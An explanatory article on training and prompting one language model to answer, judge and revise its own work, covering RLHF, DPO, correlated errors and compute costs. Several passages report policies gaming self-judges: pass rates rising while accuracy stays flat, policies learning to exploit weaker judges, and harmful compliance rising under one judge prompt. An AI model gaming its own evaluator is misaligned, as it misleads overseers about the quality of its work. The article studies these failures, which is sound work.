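# Using one language model as policy, judge and improver: how it is done, what it saves, and how it can reinforce its own errors

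## How one language model can answer, judge and revise

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers can use the same model to write an answer, judge it and revise it by changing only the prompt. They can also train the model on its own judgments and revisions, in place of labels that people would otherwise have to supply.

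Those labels are expensive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that people's feedback also becomes less informative as a model nears human level at a task.

The division into three jobs comes from OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained a single model to answer questions about a text, criticise the answers and revise them. Later that year, Anthropic trained a model on its own revisions and called the method Constitutional AI. Self-Refine (2023) had a model answer, criticise and revise without further training, and Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) used a model's scores of its own answers to train it.

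The arrangement is now used at large scale. For tasks whose answers can't be checked simply, the Chinese developer DeepSeek no longer trains a separate scoring model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also grades the answers, and DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations.

### One set of weights, several roles

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define a model as a conditional distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it produces response $y$ given prompt $x$. For a response of $H$ tokens this is a product of next-token probabilities:

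$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}, x)$$

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine this function. With the same weights, different inputs $x$ still give different distributions over $y$, which may have almost nothing in common. Prompt conditioning means changing what a model does by changing its input text while leaving its weights the same.

One language model can answer, judge and revise well only if it has learned to follow instructions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A model trained only to predict text might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in its data. After training on instructions and responses, it answers that the capital is Paris.

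Such a model needs only a different prompt for each of the three roles. It is the policy when it answers, the judge when it scores or criticises an answer, and the improver when it uses a criticism to rewrite an answer. The table shows an invented example.

| Role | Prompt (abridged) | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Answer in one sentence: which lies further north, Rome or New York City? | New York City lies further north. |
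| Judge | Read this question and answer. Point out any error, then give a score from 1 to 5. (Question and answer follow.) | Rome is at about 41.9° N and New York at about 40.7° N, so the answer is wrong. Score: 1. |
| Improver | Rewrite this answer so that it deals with the criticism. (Question, answer and criticism follow.) | Rome lies further north, by a little over one degree. |

Each role takes the previous output as part of its input. Saunders and colleagues write answering a question as $Q \to A$, critiquing the answer as $Q, A \to C$ and revising it in light of the critique as $Q, A, C \to A$. They also trained the model to predict "yes" or "no" when asked whether an answer has flaws. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

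The case above also suggests why a second pass might help, even though the model's weights were the same in both calls. The model had to answer in one sentence as policy, so it named a city immediately. When it was prompted as judge to look for errors, it wrote out the latitudes before giving its verdict.

Judges can take other forms. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a study led by Meta, the judge awards up to five points against a written rubric, and the same model then acts as a "meta-judge" that picks the better of two judgments. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that carry out tasks with many steps, such as browsing the web. Its judge predicts in words what is likely to follow from an action and uses that prediction to explain whether the action was good. In this method, the same underlying model can serve as policy, judge and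 improver, with a different prompt for each.

### Using the loop once, or training on what it produces

At inference, when somebody is using the finished model, the loop leaves the weights unchanged. In self-refinement, the model repeatedly answers, criticises its answer and revises it. In best-of-N, a simpler variant, it draws N answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Either method gives the user a better answer if the judging is good. However, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that refined outputs "evaporate when the episode ends", so the improvement doesn't carry over to the next user.

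A developer can make the gain last by training the model on the loop's results. The developer runs the loop over thousands of prompts, keeps the answers that scored well or the revised versions, and adjusts the weights so that the model produces such answers directly. Huang and colleagues call this amortization, because the search is done once, during training, and no longer has to be repeated for every question. Hong and colleagues train the policy to produce, from the ordinary prompt, the action that the improver reached only after reading a critique. They found that one revision per action was enough. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to do without extra information what it already does with it.

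A bad judgment at inference spoils one answer, but a bad judgment in training changes the weights, and the changed model then serves as both policy and judge for the next set of data. A round is one cycle of generating data and training on them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes four consecutive rounds, each starting from the model produced by the previous one.

### How the training works

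Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of those responses, token by token. The procedure is the same whether people or a model wrote the responses.

Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy, only a number, the reward, that rates whatever the policy produces. The weights then move so that high-reward answers become more likely. In the usual arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, summarise the steps. The developer first fine-tunes a model on good examples. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains a reward model $r(x, y)$ to predict their choices, commonly on the assumption that the probability of preferring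 $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A lead of one point in reward thus means a 73% chance that a person prefers that answer. Finally, the policy trains against the reward model, with the objective

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the policy from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so without the penalty the policy can drift towards odd answers that happen to score well, or end up giving only a handful of them.

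There is often a fourth network, called the value model or critic, which Lambert describes as "an additional copy of the model". Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this stage, uses it to predict the reward still to come at each token, so that the update can respond to results that beat the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the value model by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average.

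Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best policy for the objective above has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy itself. The developer can then train directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with the loss

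$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the current policy ranks the two in the wrong order. The loss does not depend on who chose the preferred answer, $y_w$. If the policy itself chose it in response to a judge prompt, the result is self-rewarding training.

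The formula for $\pi^*$ also shows roughly how much a judge's mistake can change the policy. If the judge scores one kind of answer a point too high, the odds of that answer against its rivals at the optimum rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, so these figures are rough upper limits. The penalty for moving away from the reference model does limit these undeserved gains, but it limits deserved ones too.

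### Random and systematic errors

If a model answers the question about Rome and New York fifteen times, giving Rome ten times and New York five times, its errors are random in the sense that another sample may well be right and a majority vote gives the correct answer. If it gives New York all fifteen times, the error is systematic, and more samples only repeat it. The same model, acting as judge, may well approve the error, because both roles use the same weights.

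Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the other errors became much rarer as models grew, while the self-consistent ones held steady or increased slightly. (Those models date from 2024, so the trend may not carry over to current ones.)

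The self-consistent errors were also harder to detect. Tan and colleagues scored each detection method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, a method that looks for disagreement between samples scored 0.88 on ordinary errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, the simplest form of self-judgment, scored 0.76 on ordinary errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones, so the model's verdict still carried a little information about the self-consistent errors.

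A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, shows how quickly voting runs out. If errors in $N$ attempts have an average correlation of $\rho$, the attempts are worth only

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

independent votes. At $\rho = 0.3$, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts would ever count as more than 3.4. The study's author tried to lower the correlation by giving each attempt a prompt with a different solving strategy, and it did not work. Changes of prompt moved the score by about two points either way, against a gap of eight between a larger and a smaller model. These were prompts for solving problems, and a judge prompt asks for something else, but the result is a warning against assuming that new wording brings independent errors.

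Combining several samples can improve a model's judgments, much as it can improve its answers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a vote over six judgments raised that model's average on RewardBench, a test of judges, from 87.0 to 89.6. The score rose by nearly five points on reasoning questions but did not rise on ordinary chat, where it was already 96.9 and had little room to improve. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge scored every answer eleven times, but the average still favoured long answers, so the researchers had to add a rule that picks the shortest answer among those with similar scores.

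A different model sometimes does better as judge. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, their wrong answers tend to coincide, especially if the models are accurate or share a developer. The two findings are compatible, because the 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen made such an error, including those that Llama got right. Larger panels do not remove the problem either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading models, used together as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

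### When self-judgment adds something

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model could learn from its own verdicts because it may contain information that it doesn't use in its ordinary answers. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. This is their response to the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, which seems to rule out such learning because self-training cannot create information that the model lacked.

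Some logic puzzles can be easier to check than to solve. In one used by Saunders and colleagues, the model must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such an assignment can take a long search, but finding a clause that fails only requires checking each clause once. On tasks like this, a judge with the same weights as the policy can catch mistakes that the policy could not avoid.

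Huang and colleagues found evidence beyond puzzles. They drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the answer to which the model itself gave the highest probability. Without any outside signal, this often beat the normal method of choosing the most likely token at each step.

Checking the answer to the question about Rome, by contrast, requires recalling the same two latitudes that the policy needed, and a model that has one of them wrong will probably have it wrong in both roles. Saunders and colleagues expected that training one model for both jobs would leave no gap in ability between them, so the critic could detect any mistake the answerer could. That would help with careless slips, but not with mistakes the model cannot detect in either role.

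The wording of the judge prompt can decide whether training makes a model more or less harmful. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model write its own training tasks and grade its own answers, guided by a human-written document on how it should behave. The model used one kind of judge prompt to score compliance with the document and another to score compliance with a checklist specific to the task. When they trained on the document score alone, the model carried out harmful requests more fully than before, and its harm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When they kept the same model as judge but multiplied the two scores together, the harm score fell to 14.9.

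The central question about these loops is therefore when a model's judgment of its own answer adds information and when it repeats the answer's mistake. The judge's scores cannot settle this, since a correct answer and an error the judge shares can both earn five out of five. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that even with several judges, scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them without further assumptions. Finding such an error requires an external check, a signal from outside the model such as a unit test, a known answer or a person who looks up the latitude of Rome.

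## Setting up the roles and counting the cost

Before running the loop, a developer has to decide what each role is prompted to produce and what text it is given. The developer also chooses which copy of the weights acts as judge, and whether the judge scores answers one at a time or compares them in pairs. These choices largely determine how much compute the loop uses, since the judge may be prompted to write one word or several hundred.

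### What each prompt asks for

The policy's prompt is usually just the user's request. The judge's prompt can vary more, and the simplest version asks for one word. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes such a judge, a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, Qwen3.5-9B. It receives the question, the evidence and one proposed answer. The reward is 1 if the judge replies that the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. One-word replies take little compute to generate and are easy to process, but two answers judged correct earn the same reward, even if one is much better.

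A rubric gives finer scores. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, where each conversation comes with its own list of criteria. The model checked each criterion in a separate call. If criterion $i$ is worth $p_i$ points, the answer's score is

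$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i \, \mathbb{1}[\text{criterion } i \text{ met}]}{\sum_{i:\, p_i > 0} p_i}$$

clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Separate calls make it harder for one impressive passage to sway every verdict. They are also expensive, because a question had 11 criteria on average.

The example of Rome and New York suggested that a judge does better if it reasons before giving its verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in two versions, one that reasoned before choosing between two stories and one that answered with a single letter. They compared both versions with a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. The reasoning judges agreed with the larger judge more often. But when the judges were used to train policies, the larger judge gave the higher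 rating to the policy trained with the single-letter judge in seven of eight matched settings.

The result calls for caution because the standard was also a single-letter judge and the two versions were trained differently. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories, the single-letter side won only 42. In one of its winning runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. Still, the reasoning judges showed no clear benefit in training to justify their extra computation.

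A judge that feeds an improver has to write out its criticism, because a score alone doesn't identify what to change. Hong and colleagues use five prompts on one model, three of them for the judge: one to predict what will follow from an action, one to combine that prediction with what actually happened into a training target, and one to write the critique.

### What each role may see

During training, the policy should see only what it will see in use. If its prompt included the rubric or the right answer, it would be practising an easier task than the real one. The judge and the improver can see more. Adding this material to the judge's prompt is the simplest way to give it information that the policy lacked, even though both have the same weights.

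*AgentEvolver* (2025) shows how much the information given to the judge can matter. The system writes its own practice tasks for an agent and has a language model judge the attempts. With a bare judge prompt, the agent hardly improved, even on good tasks. It did much better when the prompt included scoring principles. When the judge also had a reference solution that the system had collected while exploring the environment, the results came close to those from training on human-curated data.

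Tool output can help in a similar way. Hong and colleagues use the actual next observation, such as a reply from a shop's database, in their training targets. The same model writes both the prediction and the target, but the observation comes from the environment and can show that the prediction was wrong.

Hiding the proposed solution from the judge sometimes helps. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. In one run, the share of answers it passed rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct went from 24% to 23%. Three of five runs showed this pattern. When a verifier solved each problem itself without seeing the proposed solution, its pass rate stayed almost exactly equal to the true accuracy. That verifier was a different model, Qwen3-4B, so the change of model may account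 for part of the difference. This method works only where a program can check whether two answers match.

### Which copy of the weights acts as judge

The simplest judge is the live model, meaning the weights being trained. It needs no additional memory, and its judgments can improve along with its answers. But its scoring standard changes during training, so a score of 0.7 in the first week and 0.7 in the fourth may mean different things.

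A frozen judge, usually a copy from the start of training, keeps the standard fixed but limits how far the policy can improve. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that once the policy's answers differ only in ways a frozen judge can't detect, the policy has nothing more to learn from. They kept updating their judge on pairs of answers where they knew which was better from how the answers were made (for example, an answer assembled from solved subtasks and one written in a single attempt). Their system improved for at least ten rounds, while the systems they compared it with got worse after two. Their judge was a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the result supports updating a judge but is little evidence about sharing its weights with the policy.

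Ye and colleagues compared a live judge with a frozen one. On the hardest HealthBench questions, graded by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the policy trained against a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B scored 0.446, while policies that judged themselves with their current weights scored 0.486 and 0.500. These scores don't show whether a frozen judge is better at limiting drift over many rounds.

Between the two lies a moving average of the weights. After each training step, the judge's weights $\phi$ move a small way towards the policy's weights $\theta$:

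$$\phi_t = (1 - \alpha)\,\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\theta_t$$

The weights from $k$ steps ago then count for $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ of the average, so its mean age is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.04$ that is 24 steps, and with $\alpha = 0.001$ it is 999. *RLP* (2025), a method for training models to reason during pretraining, measures progress against a copy averaged with $\alpha = 0.001$. According to the paper, a frozen copy would fall too far behind the model, and a copy with no lag would be so similar to the model that comparing them would give no information.

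A moving-average copy can also supply reference answers. In Co-Rewarding, as *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes it, the copy answers each question several times, and the policy gets a reward for matching the copy's majority answer. Hong and colleagues use such a copy to write the judge's training targets.

Most direct comparisons of these options come from self-distillation, where the copy acts as a teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, a live one was unstable, and a moving average worked best. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried more schedules, training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions. The table gives test accuracy where they report it.

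| How the teacher's weights changed | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the policy at every step | Run failed by step 16 | – |
| Copied every 2 steps | 0.225 | – |
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0.000 |
| Never | 0.697 | – |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Copied only if rewards had risen and answer lengths were stable | – | 0.806 |

Copying the policy into the teacher every 50 steps looked best after 100 steps, but training failed completely at step 189. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to a scheduled copy made when the policy happened to be in a bad state, which the teacher then kept reinforcing. A live judge is probably less dangerous than a live teacher, because it gives one score for a whole answer rather than a target for every token. Ye and colleagues' runs with a live judge did not collapse.

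### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Scoring each answer separately takes one model call per answer and gives a number that reinforcement learning can use directly. Unlike comparing answers, it can also show that every answer to a question is bad.

The usual worry is that a model will score its own answers too generously. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave its own answers to the hard questions an average score of 0.288, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147. Such generosity harms GRPO training when it differs between answers to the same question, for instance if the judge overrates long ones. An extra 0.14 on every answer would cancel out, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which would rise by the same amount.

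When a judge compares two answers, being equally generous to both doesn't affect which one it prefers, and the comparison produces the pairs that DPO needs. Comparison also suits matters of taste, where it is easier to say which of two stories is better than to score either out of ten. Ye and colleagues note that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, judges its own answers in pairs.

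The main weakness is that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Raychev and colleagues therefore had the judge compare each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. This doubles the number of calls, which already grows quickly with the number of answers. Four answers make six pairs and need 12 calls, and eight answers need 56 calls.

### What sharing saves in memory

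A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB. RLHF with PPO usually uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, so the weights alone need 560 GB if all four are this size. If one model serves as both policy and judge, alongside a frozen reference model, the weights need 280 GB.

Models in training need far more memory than frozen ones. With Adam, a common optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), a typical setup stores these for every parameter, in addition to the 2-byte weight:

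- a gradient, at 2 bytes
- a more precise master copy of the weight, at 4 bytes
- two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each

That is 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB for each model being trained. PPO trains both the policy and the value model.

| Arrangement | Weights (GB) | Gradients and optimizer (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: policy, reference, reward and value models | 560 | 1,960 | 2,520 |
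| GRPO: policy, reference and reward models | 420 | 980 | 1,400 |
| Shared policy and judge, with a reference model | 280 | 980 | 1,260 |
| Shared policy and judge, no reference model | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |

The shared model needs half as much memory as PPO. Most of the saving, 1,120 GB, comes from dropping the value model, which GRPO does whether or not the model judges itself. Merging the reward model into the policy saves the other 140 GB, or 10% of what GRPO needs with a separate reward model. The last row corresponds to Ye and colleagues' setup, which has no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

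A judge frozen at the start of training often needs no extra memory, because it has the same weights as the reference model and can share its copy. A moving-average judge needs at least another 140 GB, and often more, because 2-byte numbers are too coarse to record its small updates. These totals exclude the working memory the models need to process text.

Developers can also shrink the frozen copies. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing the model's expert weights, which take up much of its memory, at 4 bits each. At that precision, a frozen 70-billion-parameter judge would take 35 GB. DeepSeek also distils more than ten teacher models into one, and keeps the teachers' weights in central storage until it needs them. With these methods, an extra frozen model mainly adds loading time rather than memory use.

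If the model already judges well from a prompt, sharing also saves the developer from training a separate reward model first. That training requires preference labels and, at 70 billion parameters, 1,120 GB of memory.

### What sharing doesn't save

Using one model as both policy and judge doesn't reduce the number of tokens needed for judging. Suppose the policy answers 1,000 prompts four times each, at 500 tokens an answer, for a total of 2 million tokens. If the judge then assesses each of the 4,000 answers three times, writing 200 tokens each time, it generates another 2.4 million tokens, more than half of the combined total.

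Processing the judge's input also takes computation. If a question has 100 tokens and the judge's instructions and rubric total 300, each call takes in 900 tokens, and 12,000 calls take in 10.8 million. A model processes input faster than it generates output, because it can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to generate one token at a time. An input token still takes about as much computation as an output token.

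Ye and colleagues first ran a frozen judge as a separate service, with as many GPUs (the chips that run the models) as the training used. Judging still took 70–80% of each training step's time. When the policy judged its own answers, they no longer needed the second set of GPUs, and a step took up to 30% less time. If everything else took as long as before, judging must still have taken more than half of each step's time.

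Shorter verdicts save much more. With single-word verdicts, the 2.4 million tokens of judging in the example fall to about 12,000. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, go further and do away with the judge prompt. They note that a second prompt for checking doubles the cost of each sample. In their method, the score comes from the probability that the model assigns to one particular unused token, $z$, immediately after its answer:

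$$r_s = \beta_v \big( \log \pi(z \mid x, y) - c \big)$$

Here $c$ is the average log-probability of $z$ under the reference model, which hardly varies between answers, and $\beta_v$ is a scaling constant. Training pushes $r_s$ towards 1 after correct answers and 0 after wrong ones. Computing the score takes at most one extra token, but training the model to produce it requires problems with known answers.

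### Reusing what the model has already read

A shared model offers another saving that a separate judge can't. As a language model processes text, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The software stores them in a key–value cache so that the model doesn't reprocess the earlier text for every new token.

DeepSeek uses this cache for side tasks that its chatbot may have to do before answering, such as deciding whether to search the web, writing search queries or identifying the subject. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, developers usually give such tasks to a separate small model, which has to process the whole conversation again because it can't use the main model's cache. DeepSeek's alternative, Quick Instruction, adds a special token for the task to the end of the input. The main model then does the task from the states it has already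 computed, and can do several tasks in parallel. Users wait less for the first word of the answer, and DeepSeek no longer has to maintain the small model.

DeepSeek doesn't include judging answers in its list of tasks, but the same method could be used for a judge. The judge's instructions would have to come after the question and answer, because the cache can be reused only when the preceding text is identical. In the example, the judge would then read only the 300 tokens of instructions once per answer and could generate all three verdicts from there, reducing the total it reads from 10.8 million tokens to 1.2 million. However, the judge would start from states computed while the model was committed to its answer, which may make it less likely to reassess the answer independently.

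The other condition is that the judge has the same weights as the policy, which rules out a frozen or averaged copy unless one version can use another's cache. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tested this on four pairs of successive models. The newer model had to find a value in a long list using the older model's cache. At 32,000 tokens, the older cache caused the newer model to get wrong 0.5% of the answers it would otherwise have got right in the best pair, and 78% in the worst.

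A model that borrowed another's cache also picked up some of its behaviour. DeepSeek's base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, scored 0% on the task with its own cache because it tended to repeat the question. It scored 91% at 2,000 tokens with the cache of its instruction-trained successor. A frozen judge that used the live policy's cache might therefore pick up some of the policy's habits, which would defeat much of the purpose of freezing it.

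### When a small separate judge is cheaper

The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter judge needs about a tenth as much as the 70-billion-parameter policy. The judge adds only 14 GB of weights, but it must process the question and answer from the beginning.

Let $T$ be the combined length of the question and answer, $J$ the length of the judge's instructions and verdicts, and $s$ the small judge's size as a fraction of the policy's. A shared judge that reuses the cache processes $J$ tokens at full cost, and the small judge processes $T + J$ tokens at a fraction $s$ of that cost. The shared judge needs less computation if

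$$J < \frac{s}{1 - s}\, T$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $T = 600$, the limit is 67 tokens. The example's judge uses 300 tokens of instructions and 600 of verdicts, so the small judge is far cheaper. If the policy is an agent whose work on a task runs to 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 11,000, and the shared judge wins easily. (This counts reading and writing alike and ignores the extra cost of attending to long texts.)

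The case for sharing one model across roles is stronger with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. A second copy would need memory for all 284 billion, while a separate judge that uses all of its 13 billion parameters for every token would save no compute per token.

A smaller judge takes less compute but can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. For single-letter judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. On the usual Elo scale, this means winning about 69% and 73% of comparisons with the smaller version. Their best result came from a 4-billion-parameter judge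 and a policy twice its size, so a useful judge can be smaller than the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within one model family, policies tended to learn to exploit weaker judges sooner.

One compromise is to train the small judge on a large one's verdicts. Raychev and colleagues did this, and *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system that turns a slow agent judge into a lightweight reward model. For a very small policy, the best judge may be a larger model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes no text. Sharing weights between the two would have meant giving up most of the judge's knowledge.

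### Running one system

The engineering savings are harder to quantify than the memory savings. *URPO* (2025) trains one model as both "player" and "referee", so it needs one model in memory and one training job, and each update changes both roles. A team with a separate judge has to train, test and deploy two models, and check after each policy update that the judge still scores the new answers reliably.

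When the policy and judge are the same model, a training run that damages its reasoning makes its answers worse and also makes it worse at judging them. A fault in the shared text-processing code can have the same effect. A developer can't fix a bad judge by retraining it alone, since any change to its weights also changes the policy. The developer can change only the judge prompt separately, and that prompt needs the same care as training code.

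Monitoring also needs a grader outside the loop. Ye and colleagues could not use the training rewards to compare their self-judging runs with the frozen-judge run, because different judges had produced them. They needed GPT-4.1, which had not judged during those runs, to determine which policy was better. A team that shares weights to avoid running a separate judge will still want at least one fixed grader, though it can run that grader on a small sample of answers.

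## Revising an answer without training the model

A developer can add a self-refinement loop to a finished model by writing two more prompts. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the loop in a form that later studies still use:

1. The policy writes a first answer, $y_0$, to the request $x$.
2. The judge reads $x$ and the latest answer, $y_t$, and writes feedback, $f_t$.
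3. If the stopping rule applies, the loop ends and returns $y_t$.
4. Otherwise, the improver reads $x$ with all the answers and feedback so far, and writes $y_{t+1}$. The loop then goes back to step 2.

Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four iterations. On some tasks the loop could end sooner if the judge's feedback contained a stop signal, such as a high enough score. Each iteration adds two model calls, one for the feedback and one for the revision.

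This loop normally returns the last version, even if an earlier one was better. Other researchers add an acceptance rule to decide whether each revision replaces the previous answer. For example, the revision may replace it only if the judge gives the revision a higher score, or the judge may reply KEEP or CHANGE. Such a rule can protect a good first answer only if the judge correctly identifies it as good.

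### What Self-Refine gained

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the three.

| Task | First answer | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Reply in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Make a program faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Make a program easier to read | 27.4 | 56.2 |
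| Solve school mathematics problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Invent an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Write a text using 20–30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |

The scores measure different things, so the rows aren't comparable. The mathematics figures are the share of problems solved, and the conversation figures are how often the grader preferred each version. The grader was GPT-4, which had also written and revised the replies. Madaan and colleagues report a 71% correlation between its preferences and people's on this task.

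Specific feedback greatly improved results on some tasks. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which the loop had failed to improve a program or a mathematics solution. In 33% of them the feedback gave the wrong location for the error, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. The improver mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

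The loop barely improved results in mathematics. For 94% of the solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although a quarter of its first answers were wrong. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was incorrect.

### Why other experiments found losses

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision often made answers worse. They had models answer a question, then review the answer and answer again up to twice, with no outside feedback. They also ran a version, used in earlier studies, that stopped as soon as the answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

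| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Stopping at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop from 95.5% to 91.5% amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell far too much for chance to explain. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards another option.

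The last column shows how much the stopping rule matters. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that makes the reason clear. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - a)R - aH$$

If the loop stops whenever the answer is right, it never revises a right answer, so $H$ is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Even random guessing would then raise accuracy. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that is wrong at first and then picks two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly all of the improvement to 89.7%. Only a user who already knows the right answer can apply this rule, and that user doesn't need the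 loop.

The type of task explains another part of the disagreement. Madaan and colleagues had their largest gains on tasks where many different answers are acceptable and a revision can improve an answer in many ways. Both papers tested mathematics, and neither found a real benefit there from unaided revision. Huang, Chen and colleagues limit their claim to reasoning, and accept that models may do better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate or at changing its style.

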